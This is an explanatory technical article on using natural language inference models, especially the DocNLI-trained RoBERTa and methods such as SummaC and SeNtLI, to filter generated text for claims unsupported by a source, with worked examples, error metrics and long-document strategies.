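# Document-level natural language inference as a consistency filter for generated text

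## What the filter checks and how its errors are counted

A consistency filter is a program that compares machine-written text with a source document and keeps only the sentences that the document supports. The text is typically a summary of an article or an answer that a language model wrote from a few web pages, and it often contains claims that are not in the source. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check 100 news summaries from each of three systems of the time and found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of them. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023), Chen, Xu and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3.5 documents to answer from. Human readers judged that the documents fully supported 85% of its sentences with one set and 73% with another.

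Many filters leave the comparison to a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another.

### Three sentences and three labels

Take a short invented source:

> The Harrow Street library closed on 3 March for roof repairs. The council expects the work to take six weeks. Until the library reopens, the children's reading group meets in the town hall.

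A language model might write these sentences about it:

- The children's reading group is meeting in the town hall.
- The council expects the repairs to take six months.
- The repairs will cost £40,000.

The source supports the sentence about the reading group and contradicts the one about six months. It contains nothing at all about cost.

In NLI, the premise is the text taken as given and the hypothesis is the text under test. For a filter, the premise is all or part of the source document, and the hypothesis is a generated sentence. Under the usual definition, a premise entails a hypothesis if someone who reads the premise would normally conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true, which is a looser standard than logical proof. This definition goes back to Ido Dagan and colleagues, and the *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a contest under NIST, the US standards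 institute, adopted it.

Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, define the task as a function that takes a hypothesis and a premise and returns one of three labels: entailment, neutral or contradiction. To collect training data, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction). The reading-group sentence is therefore an entailment, the six-months sentence is a contradiction, and the cost sentence is neutral.

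The line between neutral and contradiction is less clear than the library example suggests. Bowman and colleagues describe two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they are about the same sinking. When additional workers relabelled a tenth of the collection, they agreed least on the neutral pairs (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction).

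A filter can ignore the distinction between neutral and contradiction. An invented cost is as useless as a wrong duration to someone who wants a summary of the library notice, so the filter treats both as "not supported". Falke and colleagues told their crowdworkers to do the same, and *DocNLI* (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021), a dataset with document-length premises, merges the two labels into one, not_entail. Some cases remain unclear even with merged labels. For instance, "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York, and the filter still has to choose a label.

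A filter's errors depend on how it merges the three labels into accept and reject. It could accept a sentence when the entailment score is high, or it could accept any sentence without a high contradiction score, which lets neutral sentences through. Schuster and colleagues tried both rules on the DocNLI test pairs with a cut-off of 0.5. Of the pairs that the entailment rule accepted, 22% were real entailments, compared with 18% for the contradiction rule. Both figures are low partly because only about 12% of the test pairs are entailments. The entailment rule found fewer of the real entailments, 80% compared with 97% for the contradiction rule. After the cut-offs were tuned on 500 labelled pairs, the entailment rule also balanced the two kinds of error better.

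Some sentences are only partly right, such as "The reading group meets in the town hall, which has better heating." Chen and colleagues had their readers mark such cases separately (6% of about 3,900 sentences) but counted them as unsupported when testing automatic checkers. A filter that keeps or drops whole sentences must also count them as unsupported, because a sentence is supported only if all of its content follows from the source.

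### Support and truth

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes fact checking, which tests a claim against everything known, from consistency checking, which tests it against one source that may itself be wrong. The filter should therefore reject the sentence about the repairs even if they really will cost £40,000, because the source does not support it. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) calls a summary of this kind "accurate but inconsistent". If the library in fact closed on 4 March and the notice has the date wrong, a sentence that repeats "3 March" is false but passes.

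The difference between unsupported and false text can be large in practice. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer questions without documents, then compared the answers with documents that another system had gathered for the same questions. The documents fully supported only 22% of the sentences. The other 78% are not necessarily false, because a question can have several good answers, each of which may rest on different documents. Laban and colleagues report earlier work in which the unsupported material that news summarisers of around 2020 added was mostly false, but a model that knows more may well add true material.

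The NIST guidelines allow a reader to use background knowledge to judge whether a text entails a claim, but the claim cannot rest on that knowledge alone. The library notice supports "A public building closed in March" if the reader knows that a library is a public building. It does not entail "Libraries lend books", which is true whatever the notice contains. An NLI model with extensive world knowledge may not follow this rule reliably.

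### From the text to a decision

A filter works through the following steps.

1. Split the generated text into units, usually sentences.
2. Pair each sentence, as the hypothesis, with the source as the premise. The premise may be the whole document or each of its parts in turn.
3. Run the NLI model on every pair and record the entailment score, a number between 0 and 1.
4. Where one sentence has several scores, aggregate them into one, for instance by taking the highest.
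5. Compare the result with a threshold.
6. Keep the sentence if it passes. If it fails, drop it or send it on to a person, a slower checker or a program that rewrites it.

Laban and colleagues give a worked case, with a document of four sentences and a summary of three. Their NLI model produced these entailment scores:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
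| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Two of the three summary sentences have a document sentence that clearly supports them. The third has no supporting sentence, and any sensible threshold rejects it. When the model received the whole document and the whole summary as a single pair, it gave a score of 0.91 despite the unsupported sentence.

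### The first attempts

Falke and colleagues had used the same arithmetic two years earlier, to choose between summaries. A summariser that searches for likely wordings ends up with many candidate summaries of one article. They replaced its first choice with the candidate S that had the highest value of

score(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ max_d N(d, sⱼ)

where N(d, sⱼ) is the entailment score of summary sentence sⱼ given document sentence d, and n is the number of sentences in the summary. They took the maximum over the document because one supporting sentence is enough, and the mean over the summary because all of its sentences need support. For the summary in the table above the formula gives 0.67.

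Reranking summaries with NLI models did not work well. On 107 articles that had both correct and incorrect candidates, the summariser's own first choice was incorrect 42.1% of the time. Reranking with the strongest of five NLI models, a version of the language model BERT, lowered this to 28.0%, but the weakest raised it to 51.4%, slightly worse than picking at random. The BERT model was not yet available for the final test, which used an older model called ESIM on 100 other articles. With ESIM reranking, the share of incorrect summaries went from 26% to 29%. Laban and colleagues later cited this as an increase in errors, but 11 summaries improved and 14 got worse, so it is safer to conclude only that reranking did not help.

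Their test on single sentences is more informative. Each of its 373 cases paired a source sentence with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The best of the five models scored the incorrect one higher in 32.4% of cases, while people preferred it in 16.1%. In one example, the source reported that a house built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five models gave a probability of at least 96% to the claim that the house "was built for inspection". Nearly every word of the claim is in the source, and Falke and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on this overlap. They also named the training data as a possible cause, because it was not much like news.

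Kryściński and colleagues objected to pairing single source sentences with single generated sentences, because a generated sentence may combine facts from several places and a source sentence may make sense only next to its neighbours. For example, the library notice supports "The roof repairs should take six weeks", but no single sentence in it does, because the one that mentions six weeks refers only to "the work". They therefore trained a classifier, FactCC, to check one summary sentence against the whole document. They used rules to generate about a million training examples. A sentence taken from a news article, or a paraphrase of it, was labelled consistent, and the same sentence with a swapped name, number or pronoun, or an added "not", was labelled inconsistent.

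Laban and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same failures. They think a model trained on sentences should be given sentences, and that combining the scores is the part that takes skill.

### Counting the errors

Suppose human readers have labelled 200 generated sentences, and a filter has judged the same 200. The counts here are invented.

| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects | Total |
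|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Unsupported | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

The 10 unsupported sentences that got through are false accepts, and the 16 supported sentences that the filter threw away are false rejects. The base rate, the share of supported sentences before filtering, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The usual measures follow from these counts:

- Precision is the supported share of what the filter accepts: 144/154, or 94%.
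- Recall is the share of supported sentences that survive: 144/160, or 90%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.92.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on supported sentences (144/160) and on unsupported ones (30/40), which gives 82.5%.

Precision probably matters most to someone who will use the filtered text. Filtering reduces the share of unsupported sentences from 20% to 6.5%, but it also removes a tenth of the supported ones.

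Precision depends on the share of sentences that are supported, so it does not carry over from one kind of text to another. If the same filter, with the same error rates, checks 200 sentences of which only 20 are supported, it accepts 18 of those 20 and 45 of the other 180. Its precision falls to 29%, while its balanced accuracy stays at 82.5%. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for this stability, since the six datasets in their benchmark have base rates from 6.6% to 90.6%. But for the same reason, a user cannot infer from a good balanced accuracy how much of the kept text will be supported.

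F1 can be high for a useless filter when most sentences are supported. A filter that accepts all 200 sentences in the table has a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.89, only slightly below the 0.92 of the filter that rejects some of them. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. F1 also failed to separate two models in tests by Kryściński and colleagues on news sentences, about 85% of which were consistent with their source. FactCC and a BERT model trained on ordinary NLI pairs both had an F1 of 0.86, but their balanced accuracies were 72.65% and 51.39%. On a second set of summaries, which reworded their sources more freely, the NLI model had the higher balanced accuracy, at 59.92% compared with 54.11% for FactCC.

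F1 also depends on which class is the target. All the figures so far used "supported". With "unsupported" as the target, the filter in the table has a precision of 30/46 and a recall of 30/40, and its F1 drops from 0.92 to 0.70 even though its decisions are the same.

Published work differs on which class the F1 score is for. Yin and colleagues score the "entail" class, as their random baseline confirms. Since 12% of the pairs are entailed, random guessing should give an F1 of about 20 out of 100, and they report 19.91 on the test set. Their best model reached 61.20. A reader who thought the score was for "not_entail" would wrongly conclude that the model did worse than random guessing, which would score about 64 on that class.

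Chen and colleagues name unsupported sentences as the target class for F1. In answers by WebGPT, a model trained to write from web pages, 94.9% of sentences were supported, so a rule that calls every sentence supported has an accuracy of 94.9% but an F1 of zero. A model trained on DocNLI was less accurate, at 91.2%, but had an F1 of 31.3. In the two sets of answers that models wrote without documents, most sentences were unsupported, and a rule that calls every sentence unsupported also has an F1 of zero. This is possible only if supported sentences were the target class in those two sets. The average F1 of 47.0 they report for the DocNLI-trained model therefore mixes two different measures.

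Reporting a separate F1 for each class avoids this problem. Schuster and colleagues do this for a collection of legal contracts, on which one earlier model has an F1 of 0.834 for entailment and 0.357 for contradiction.

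## How the DocNLI model was trained and what its score means

Yin and colleagues further trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model built to analyze text rather than generate it, on DocNLI's 942,314 training pairs. The resulting model scored an F1 of 61.20, and they released it along with the data. They labeled most of the pairs based on how each pair was made, rather than by having people read them. This affects which errors the model learns to detect.

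### Five collections

Two of the five collections behind DocNLI, ANLI and SQuAD, have single sentences as hypotheses. ANLI is an earlier NLI dataset with short paragraphs as premises. People wrote sentences that the best model at the time got wrong, some of these sentences were used to train a stronger model, and the writers then did the same for that model, for three rounds in all. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. An earlier project used a neural network to turn each question and answer into a statement, which is paired with the paragraph and labeled "entail" if the answer is right and "not_entail" if it is wrong. ANLI supplies 162,865 training pairs and SQuAD 50,000, together about 23% of the total.

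The other three collections are news articles with summaries by people:

- DUC2001 has 600 articles, with summaries of about 100 words.
- CNN/DailyMail has about 312,000 articles, each with three or four summary sentences.
- Curation has 40,000 summaries by professional writers.

An article and its own summary make an "entail" pair. These collections contain no false summaries, so Yin and colleagues had to make them.

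### Making false summaries

They altered the human summaries in three ways:

- **Word replacement.** They masked eight verbs, nouns, names or numbers and had BERT fill each gap with the likeliest word.
- **Entity replacement.** They exchanged five named entities, such as people, places or dates, for others of the same type. The substitute came from the summary if it had another entity of that type, and otherwise from the article. They skipped summaries with fewer than five entities.
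- **Sentence replacement.** They removed one sentence at random and had CTRL, a text generator, write a new one from the text before it.

One Curation summary reports that Britain's Serious Fraud Office has dropped an investigation into three businessmen. Word replacement changes the summary to say that the office has "launched" the investigation. Entity replacement makes it nearly nonsense: the company Unaoil drops the investigation, and the Serious Fraud Office becomes an oil consultancy. Sentence replacement leaves the opening intact and adds that a spokesman was "unable to confirm or deny" that there had been an inquiry.

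Yin and colleagues read 200 of the false summaries and found that none was true of its article. They think this is mainly because they had replaced so much of the text. Some of the summaries were ungrammatical, including one in which two dates were swapped and a company announced a conference call "on 2025".

### Pairs that make the premise matter

A classifier can learn to recognise doctored writing without comparing it with anything. Yin and colleagues tested for this by training RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, and on the first version of the dataset it did clearly better than chance. A model of this kind would be useless in a filter, where an unsupported sentence can be perfectly well written. They therefore added two kinds of pair, the last two rows here:

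| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Human summary | entail | Training, development, test |
| Article | False summary | not_entail | Training, development, test |
| False summary with one extra sentence | The same false summary | entail | Training only |
| False summary | Human summary | not_entail | Training, development, test |

This design makes every summary, human-written or false, appear equally often under both labels in training, so the model has to use the premise to choose a label. On the final test set, the model given only the hypothesis had an F1 of 22.02, barely above the 19.91 of random guessing.

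With this remedy, an article with three false summaries yields four "entail" pairs, and in three of them the premise repeats the hypothesis word for word. The model can label those three correctly by detecting the copying, so Yin and colleagues kept such pairs out of the test set. Training on them may still strengthen the model's tendency to accept a claim because its words are in the source, which Falke and colleagues suspected in older models.

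A later test of the same kind had a different result. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a smaller RoBERTa on DocNLI hypotheses alone, and it chose the right label 78.46% of the time. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 53.55%. If their sample had contained all the added pairs, no such model could have scored this high, since even a perfect score on ANLI and SQuAD with random guessing on the rest would give only about 61%. They probably used mostly pairs with an article as the premise. Anyone who retrains on part of DocNLI should therefore check that it includes the added pairs.

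### Size, length and test results

| | entail | not_entail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 466,653 | 475,661 | 942,314 |
| Development | 28,890 | 205,368 | 234,258 |
| Test | 33,128 | 233,958 | 267,086 |

The training set is balanced, unlike the development and test sets, and its mix of sources is also different. ANLI and SQuAD make up about 4% of the test set, so the test F1 almost entirely measures how well a model tells human summaries from doctored ones.

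Most premises have fewer than 150 words, because summaries also serve as premises, but many have between 150 and 900. Most hypotheses are longer than one sentence. After removing ANLI, Schuster and colleagues counted an average of 99 tokens (words or pieces of words) per hypothesis, several times the length of a typical generated sentence.

| Model | Test F1 for "entail" |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.91 |
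| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 22.02 |
| Longformer-base | 44.42 |
| RoBERTa-large | 61.20 |

RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, counting hypothesis and premise together, and any text beyond that is cut off. If the evidence for a summary is near the end of a long article, the training label is "entail" even though the model's input doesn't include that evidence. Users can work within the limit by splitting the source into chunks.

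Longformer, a variant of RoBERTa, can read up to 4,096 tokens, so its low score is surprising. Yin and colleagues ran it with a limit of about 1,300 tokens and guessed that they had lacked the computing power to find good settings. In *R2F*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) instead blame its design, which saves memory by simplifying the comparison between words. They think the task needs the full comparison. Longformer-base is also smaller than the RoBERTa model in the table. Wang and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-base and got 55.41, so size accounts for about 6 of the 17 points between the two models in the table and leaves 11 unexplained.

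F1 falls as hypotheses get longer. Schuster and colleagues saw the same trend with their own model and suggest that a longer hypothesis is more likely to contain several claims that a reader could question. The trend is mildly encouraging for a filter that checks single sentences.

Wang and colleagues also report the recall and precision behind RoBERTa-large's score. On "entail", its recall is 94.99% but its precision is only 45.15%. The precision is low largely because few of the pairs are labeled "entail". The model accepts about 16% of the "not_entail" pairs, and with the same error rates on text that is 80% supported, its precision would be 96%. The error rates may differ on real generated text.

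### Results on other tasks

Yin and colleagues also tested the model on tasks outside the dataset. The FEVER task is to judge whether Wikipedia sentences support a claim, and they merged its labels into two. MCTest consists of fictional stories written in a children's style, with four possible answers to each question, and the answer the model scores highest is taken as its choice. They compared the model with the same RoBERTa-large trained on ANLI alone and on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The figures are accuracy percentages.

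| Training data | FEVER | MCTest-160 | MCTest-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 50.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| MNLI | 86.64 | 75.41 | 70.66 |
| ANLI | 87.51 | 82.50 | 78.66 |
| DocNLI | 88.84 | 90.00 | 85.83 |
| DocNLI, then the task itself | 89.44 | 90.83 | 90.66 |

ANLI is part of DocNLI, so the difference between those two rows is the gain from adding the other four collections, about 7 points on MCTest and only 1.3 on FEVER. The MCTest gain may come partly from SQuAD, whose questions and answers, like MCTest's, were turned into statements. The document-length training helped little on FEVER, which is closer to what a filter does because each claim is a short sentence to check against evidence.

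The model also does well on ordinary sentence pairs. With MNLI's labels merged into two, it classified 91.13% of pairs correctly without any MNLI training, compared with 93.95% for a RoBERTa-large model trained on MNLI. Yin and colleagues attribute the DocNLI model's result to ANLI.

### From two logits to one score

To judge a pair, the program joins the hypothesis and the premise into one input. RoBERTa turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final layer reduces that list to two, called logits, one for each label. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. If *a* is the logit for "entail" and *b* the logit for "not_entail", the entailment score is

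score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The first form is the softmax function, which makes the scores of the two labels add up to 1. The second is the sigmoid function, and it shows that only the difference between the logits matters. Logits of 2.5 and −0.5 give the same score as logits of 5 and 2:

| a − b | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.953 |
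| 5 | 0.993 |

Scores bunch together near 0 and 1, so a small gap between two scores can hide a large gap between the logits. *Mask-to-Correct+* (Santra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a DocNLI model to help choose between corrected versions of a claim. Given evidence from a search, the model scored "The Giver is a TV show" at 0.975 and the correct version, "The Giver is a film", at 0.997. On the logit scale, these scores are 3.7 and 5.8, so the correct claim scored higher by a fair margin. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted both. The correction system chose the false claim because it also rewards staying close to the original wording.

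A score of 0.975 therefore does not mean that the claim has a 97.5% chance of being supported. Schuster and colleagues warn against reading the softmax scores of their own NLI model as probabilities, especially on unfamiliar text. With DocNLI, the base rate also changes between training and use. Suppose the scores were perfectly reliable on the balanced training mix, so that 80% of the pairs with a score of 0.8 were entailments, which is odds of 4 to 1. In the test set, entailments are about seven times rarer relative to the other pairs, so the odds for the same score drop to about 0.58 to 1, a probability of 37%. In text where 80% of the claims are supported, the same score would mean a probability of about 94%.

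Training may also push the model's scores towards the extremes. This kind of training usually minimises the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label, which keeps falling as that score rises from 0.9 to 0.99. When the errors in the training pairs are easy to detect, the model can learn to give scores near 0 or 1 with little penalty, because it is rarely wrong on those pairs.

### Which errors the training covers

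Many of the errors in DocNLI are easy to detect. If eight words in a summary have been replaced, the model only has to detect one of them. Sentence replacement changes a single sentence, but that whole sentence is invented. An error in generated text can be much smaller, such as a sentence that has the library repairs taking six months instead of six weeks. The training data includes some sentences with a single wrong detail, from ANLI and SQuAD, but they are less common. They are even rarer in the test set, so a good F1 there is weak evidence that the model would catch this kind of error.

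Schuster and colleagues also object that the labels record where a text came from, and an altered text can still agree with the source. If BERT replaces "car" with "vehicle", the summary may stay true while its label becomes "not_entail". The check of 200 false summaries found no such cases when the premise was the article, which suggests that they are rare there, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

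In labeling the human summaries, Yin and colleagues also assumed that all of them were supported, but their own example raises doubt about this. In the summary, the three businessmen are accused of paying for contracts in Iraq, but the extract they print from the article mentions Iraq only in connection with another man's conviction.

Utama and colleagues built the Falsesum dataset to get more realistic errors. They took single summary sentences from CNN/DailyMail, removed some of the phrases, and trained the language model T5 to fill the gaps from a jumbled list of phrases in the article and the summary. When they generated the false sentences, they left the correct phrases off the list, so T5 had to insert a wrong phrase or invent one. The results read more naturally than DocNLI's false sentences, and a hypothesis-only model was less accurate at detecting them, at 69.38%. But Falsesum's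 labels are less reliable than DocNLI's, because DocNLI's cruder errors more reliably make a sentence false. In a manual check of 200 Falsesum sentences, only 86% of those with misplaced facts and 81% of those with invented facts were inconsistent with the article.

To compare the datasets, Utama and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on MNLI plus 100,000 examples from one dataset at a time. They tested each model on four collections of machine-written summaries that people had checked. They measured balanced accuracy on three collections and, on the fourth, the share of articles for which the model ranked a correct summary first. The overall figure is the average of these results.

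| Added to MNLI | Overall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.43 |
| ANLI | 53.19 |
| DocNLI | 55.35 |
| FactCC | 69.02 |
| Falsesum | 74.17 |

The model with DocNLI did little better than a rule that always gives the same answer, which scores 50.11. A model trained on MNLI alone reached 66.63 when it checked the article sentence by sentence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the released DocNLI model, which is larger and saw all the training pairs. Falsesum also benefited from having single-sentence hypotheses, like most of the test summaries. FactCC's rule-made errors helped far more than DocNLI's, though they are hardly more natural, so single-sentence examples made from news articles may matter as much as realistic errors.

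### One error in a long passage

*Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that in DocNLI a small contradiction can make a whole passage "not_entail" even if the source supports most of it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a five-sentence summary of an article about Hurricane Andrew. The article supports four of the sentences, but the other places the hurricane in 1989, so the whole summary is labeled "not_entail".

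When each hypothesis sentence in 100 long test pairs was labelled, 57% of the sentences were supported, although 84% of the passages were "not_entail". A low score for a passage therefore does not show how much of it is wrong, and a filter that drops every low-scoring passage will throw away many supported sentences.

Canby and colleagues deal with the problem by adding a question to each pair. A generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty is labeled "entail" for the question about his profession and "not_entail" for the one about his birth date. A person or another model must write the questions.

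Wang and colleagues' system, R2F, scores individual sentences instead. For each hypothesis sentence, it finds the five premise sentences that share the most words with it, and a RoBERTa model scores the hypothesis sentence against those five. The lowest sentence score becomes the passage score. Training uses only passage labels. With RoBERTa-large, R2F's test F1 was 64.28, about 3 points higher than the original model's. Precision rose from 45% to 51%, while recall fell from 95% to 88%.

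The higher F1 does not prove that R2F bases its decisions on the right evidence. When Wang and colleagues gave the RoBERTa-base version five random premise sentences, the average of its F1 scores for the two labels fell only from 74.22 to 70.98. Most test pairs are unsupported, and an unsupported claim remains unsupported whichever sentences the model reads. On the hand-labelled sentences, which are a stricter test, R2F chose the right label 76% of the time with its normal search and 67% with random evidence. Calling every sentence supported would have scored about 57%.

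### Checking the labels before use

DocNLI has two labels, but Santra and colleagues describe it as having three: entailment, contradiction and neutral. They also link to the original RoBERTa-large, which was not trained on DocNLI, so using it unchanged would give meaningless scores. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists two classes stored as numbers. Neither the catalogue nor the README in Yin and colleagues' repository specifies which number means "entail".

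If a program reads the wrong logit, every score *s* becomes 1 − *s*, and the filter keeps text it should reject. This produces no error message, but a user can catch it by confirming that the model has two outputs and then scoring a few pairs with obvious answers. With the library notice as the premise, "The library closed on 3 March" should score close to 1, and "The library never closed" should score close to 0.

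Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "doc-nli"* describes a repackaged version of DocNLI that stores the labels as text and has 861,708 training pairs, about 9% fewer than the original. Its test set is also smaller, at 243,460 pairs, so an F1 measured on it is not strictly comparable with the published 61.20.

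## Fitting a long source to the model

The DocNLI model reads at most 512 tokens, a little under 400 words, and many sources are far longer. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives lengths of 15,000 to 30,000 tokens for contracts and 20,000 to 50,000 for clinical trial reports. A filter for such documents has to drop part of the source, split it, or use a model that accepts longer inputs.

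The table below compares five procedures on an invented source D, which has 400 sentences of 30 tokens each, or 12,000 tokens in all. The generated sentence h also has 30 tokens. N(p, h) is the entailment score of h given the premise p, and a pass is one run of the NLI model.

| Procedure | Score of h | Passes | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | N(start of D, h) | 1 | about 510 |
| Whole document | N(D, h) | 1 | 12,030 |
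| Sentence by sentence | maxᵢ N(dᵢ, h), over all sentences dᵢ | 400 | 24,000 |
| Large chunks | maxⱼ N(cⱼ, h), over all chunks cⱼ | about 25 | about 12,750 |
| Retrieval | maxₖ N(pₖ, h), over the three closest passages pₖ | 3 | 360 |

The retrieval row leaves out the cost of finding the passages, which a smaller and faster model does.

### Truncation

Most software truncates by default, keeping the start of the source and discarding the rest. In the example, the model would read 4% of the document. Truncation does less harm with news articles, which tend to put the main facts first. This may be one reason the truncated RoBERTa-large did so well on DocNLI. The later text still has some value there, since Longformer's F1 generally rose when Yin and colleagues let it read more tokens of each pair.

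Schuster and colleagues tested their model on DocNLI pairs with hypotheses of up to 20 tokens. It did well on premises much longer than those in its training data, but its F1 dropped sharply near the input limit, where truncation begins.

Truncating a source can cause false rejects or false accepts, depending on how the model treats a claim whose evidence has been cut. An entailment model should give such a claim a low score, which leads to a false reject if the full source supports it. Liu and colleagues found the opposite error in another type of checker, which marks each word of an answer as supported or unsupported. They tested it on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, after inserting false passages into half of the answers. A version limited to 8,000 tokens had a recall of only 0.06 on the false content, compared with 0.55 for a version that could read 32,000. Without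 the evidence, the 8,000-token version apparently treated almost everything as supported.

### One sentence at a time

Schuster and colleagues built a model called SeNtLI to avoid truncation. It is a version of the language model T5, which they trained on five NLI datasets whose premises average between 17 and 80 tokens. Splitting a document into sentences gives the model premises of about the length it was trained on. SeNtLI scores h against every sentence and keeps the highest score for each label:

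best entailment = maxᵢ P(entailment | dᵢ, h)

best contradiction = maxᵢ P(contradiction | dᵢ, h)

SeNtLI outputs the label with the larger of the two scores if that score is above 0.5, and "neutral" otherwise. SummaC-ZS, the method Laban and colleagues used to produce the table of scores for a four-sentence document, takes the same maximum but uses only the entailment scores.

Splitting the premise raised SeNtLI's F1 from 0.21 to 0.41 on DocNLI pairs with a premise of more than 512 tokens and a hypothesis of up to 20. The improvement is large, but it is hard to judge how good 0.41 is because Schuster and colleagues do not give the share of entailments among these pairs.

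SeNtLI was also tested on ContractNLI, a collection of contracts that average about 2,400 tokens and 80 sentences. Each hypothesis is a short statement about a contract, and annotators marked the passages that show whether it is true. SeNtLI's top-ranked passage was one of the marked ones 61% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a random choice.

The scores were also better at finding evidence than common measures of similarity. When each method was set to find 80% of the marked passages, 41% of what SeNtLI returned was correct, against 31% for SentenceT5, which compares sentences by meaning, and 6% for a method based on shared words. Schuster and colleagues think this is because a sentence can resemble a claim without bearing on whether the claim is true. For example, "The council will discuss whether to pay for the repairs" resembles "The council will pay for the repairs" but does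 not support it.

Finding the right passage did not always lead to the right label, so they added a second step called reranking:

1. Take the K sentences with the highest entailment scores and the K with the highest contradiction scores.
2. Join them into one premise, with the supporting sentences first, and score h against it.
3. Repeat with the contradicting sentences first, and average the two results.

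Reranking lets the model weigh evidence for and against a claim together. On ContractNLI, it raised the average F1 for entailment and contradiction from 0.415 to 0.511 with K = 1, and to 0.528 with K = 5. The gain almost disappeared when SeNtLI was also trained on ContractNLI (0.637 without reranking and 0.639 with K = 1), and reranking did not help on the long DocNLI pairs. The DocNLI model has no contradiction score, so a filter that uses it could join only the strongest supporting sentences.

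### The cost of taking the maximum

With the maximum, one mistaken high score is enough to let an unsupported claim through, and a longer source gives the model more chances to make that mistake. Suppose that none of the n sentences in a source supports a claim, and that each has a probability q of scoring above the threshold anyway. If these errors are independent, the probability that the claim passes is

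1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.5%, the result depends heavily on the length of the source:

| Sentences in the source | Chance that an unsupported claim passes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 33 (a news article) | 15% |
| 400 | 87% |

Keeping the chance at 5% with 400 sentences would require q to be about 1 in 7,800. But real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that wrongly accepts a claim because of one sentence may do the same for similar sentences, while other claims never get a high score from any sentence. The true chance for 400 sentences is therefore probably below 87%, but it should still rise with length, so a threshold that works on news articles may be too low for long reports.

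Laban and colleagues developed SummaC-Conv because they also considered the maximum too sensitive to single errors. For each summary sentence, it sorts the entailment scores of all source sentences into 50 equal bins between 0 and 1, then computes

score = Σₖ wₖ × cₖ

where cₖ is the number of scores in bin k and wₖ is a learned weight. With five bins instead of 50, the scores 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 would give the counts 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. They learned the weights from 10,000 of FactCC's rule-made examples.

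SummaC-Conv had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% over six news datasets, compared with 72.1% for SummaC-ZS, but on the summaries from Falke and colleagues, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 64.7%. One of the larger gains, from 83.8% to 89.5%, was on the FactCC test set, which comes from the same project as the training examples. The counts grow with the length of the source, so weights learned on news articles may not suit a document with hundreds of sentences.

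### What single sentences leave out

Kryściński and colleagues' objection to single-sentence premises also applies to SeNtLI and SummaC, and taking the maximum score does not remove it. The claim "The reading group will probably meet in the town hall until mid-April" needs all three sentences of the library notice to support it. Each sentence alone should get a low score, so the maximum is also low and the filter rejects a supported claim.

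Missing context can also cause false accepts. Suppose a source has the sentences "Anna Holt has run the library since 2015. She retires in June." Given only the second sentence, a model that assumes the premise and hypothesis are about the same person will accept "Anna Holt retires in June", but it may also accept the unsupported claim "The mayor retires in June." Training on crowdsourced pairs may encourage this assumption, because the two texts in a pair usually describe the same scene.

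How much this matters depends on the text. Schuster and colleagues did not find it a problem in the documents they tested, where most sentences make sense alone. When Laban and colleagues tried two-sentence blocks on news articles, the balanced accuracy of SummaC-Conv rose only from 74.4% to 74.7%. Dialogue is probably harder, because speakers often refer to what someone else has just said.

One remedy is to rewrite each source sentence so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with "Anna Holt". Schuster and colleagues mention this but do not try it. A simpler remedy is to use longer premises.

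### Larger chunks

*Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (Lattimer, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCALE, a checker that splits the source into chunks of 512 tokens. For each chunk, Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned language model, is prompted to answer yes or no to whether the chunk implies the generated sentence. The chunk's entailment score is the probability of "Yes" after a softmax over the logits for "Yes" and "No". The sentence's final score is the highest score over all chunks.

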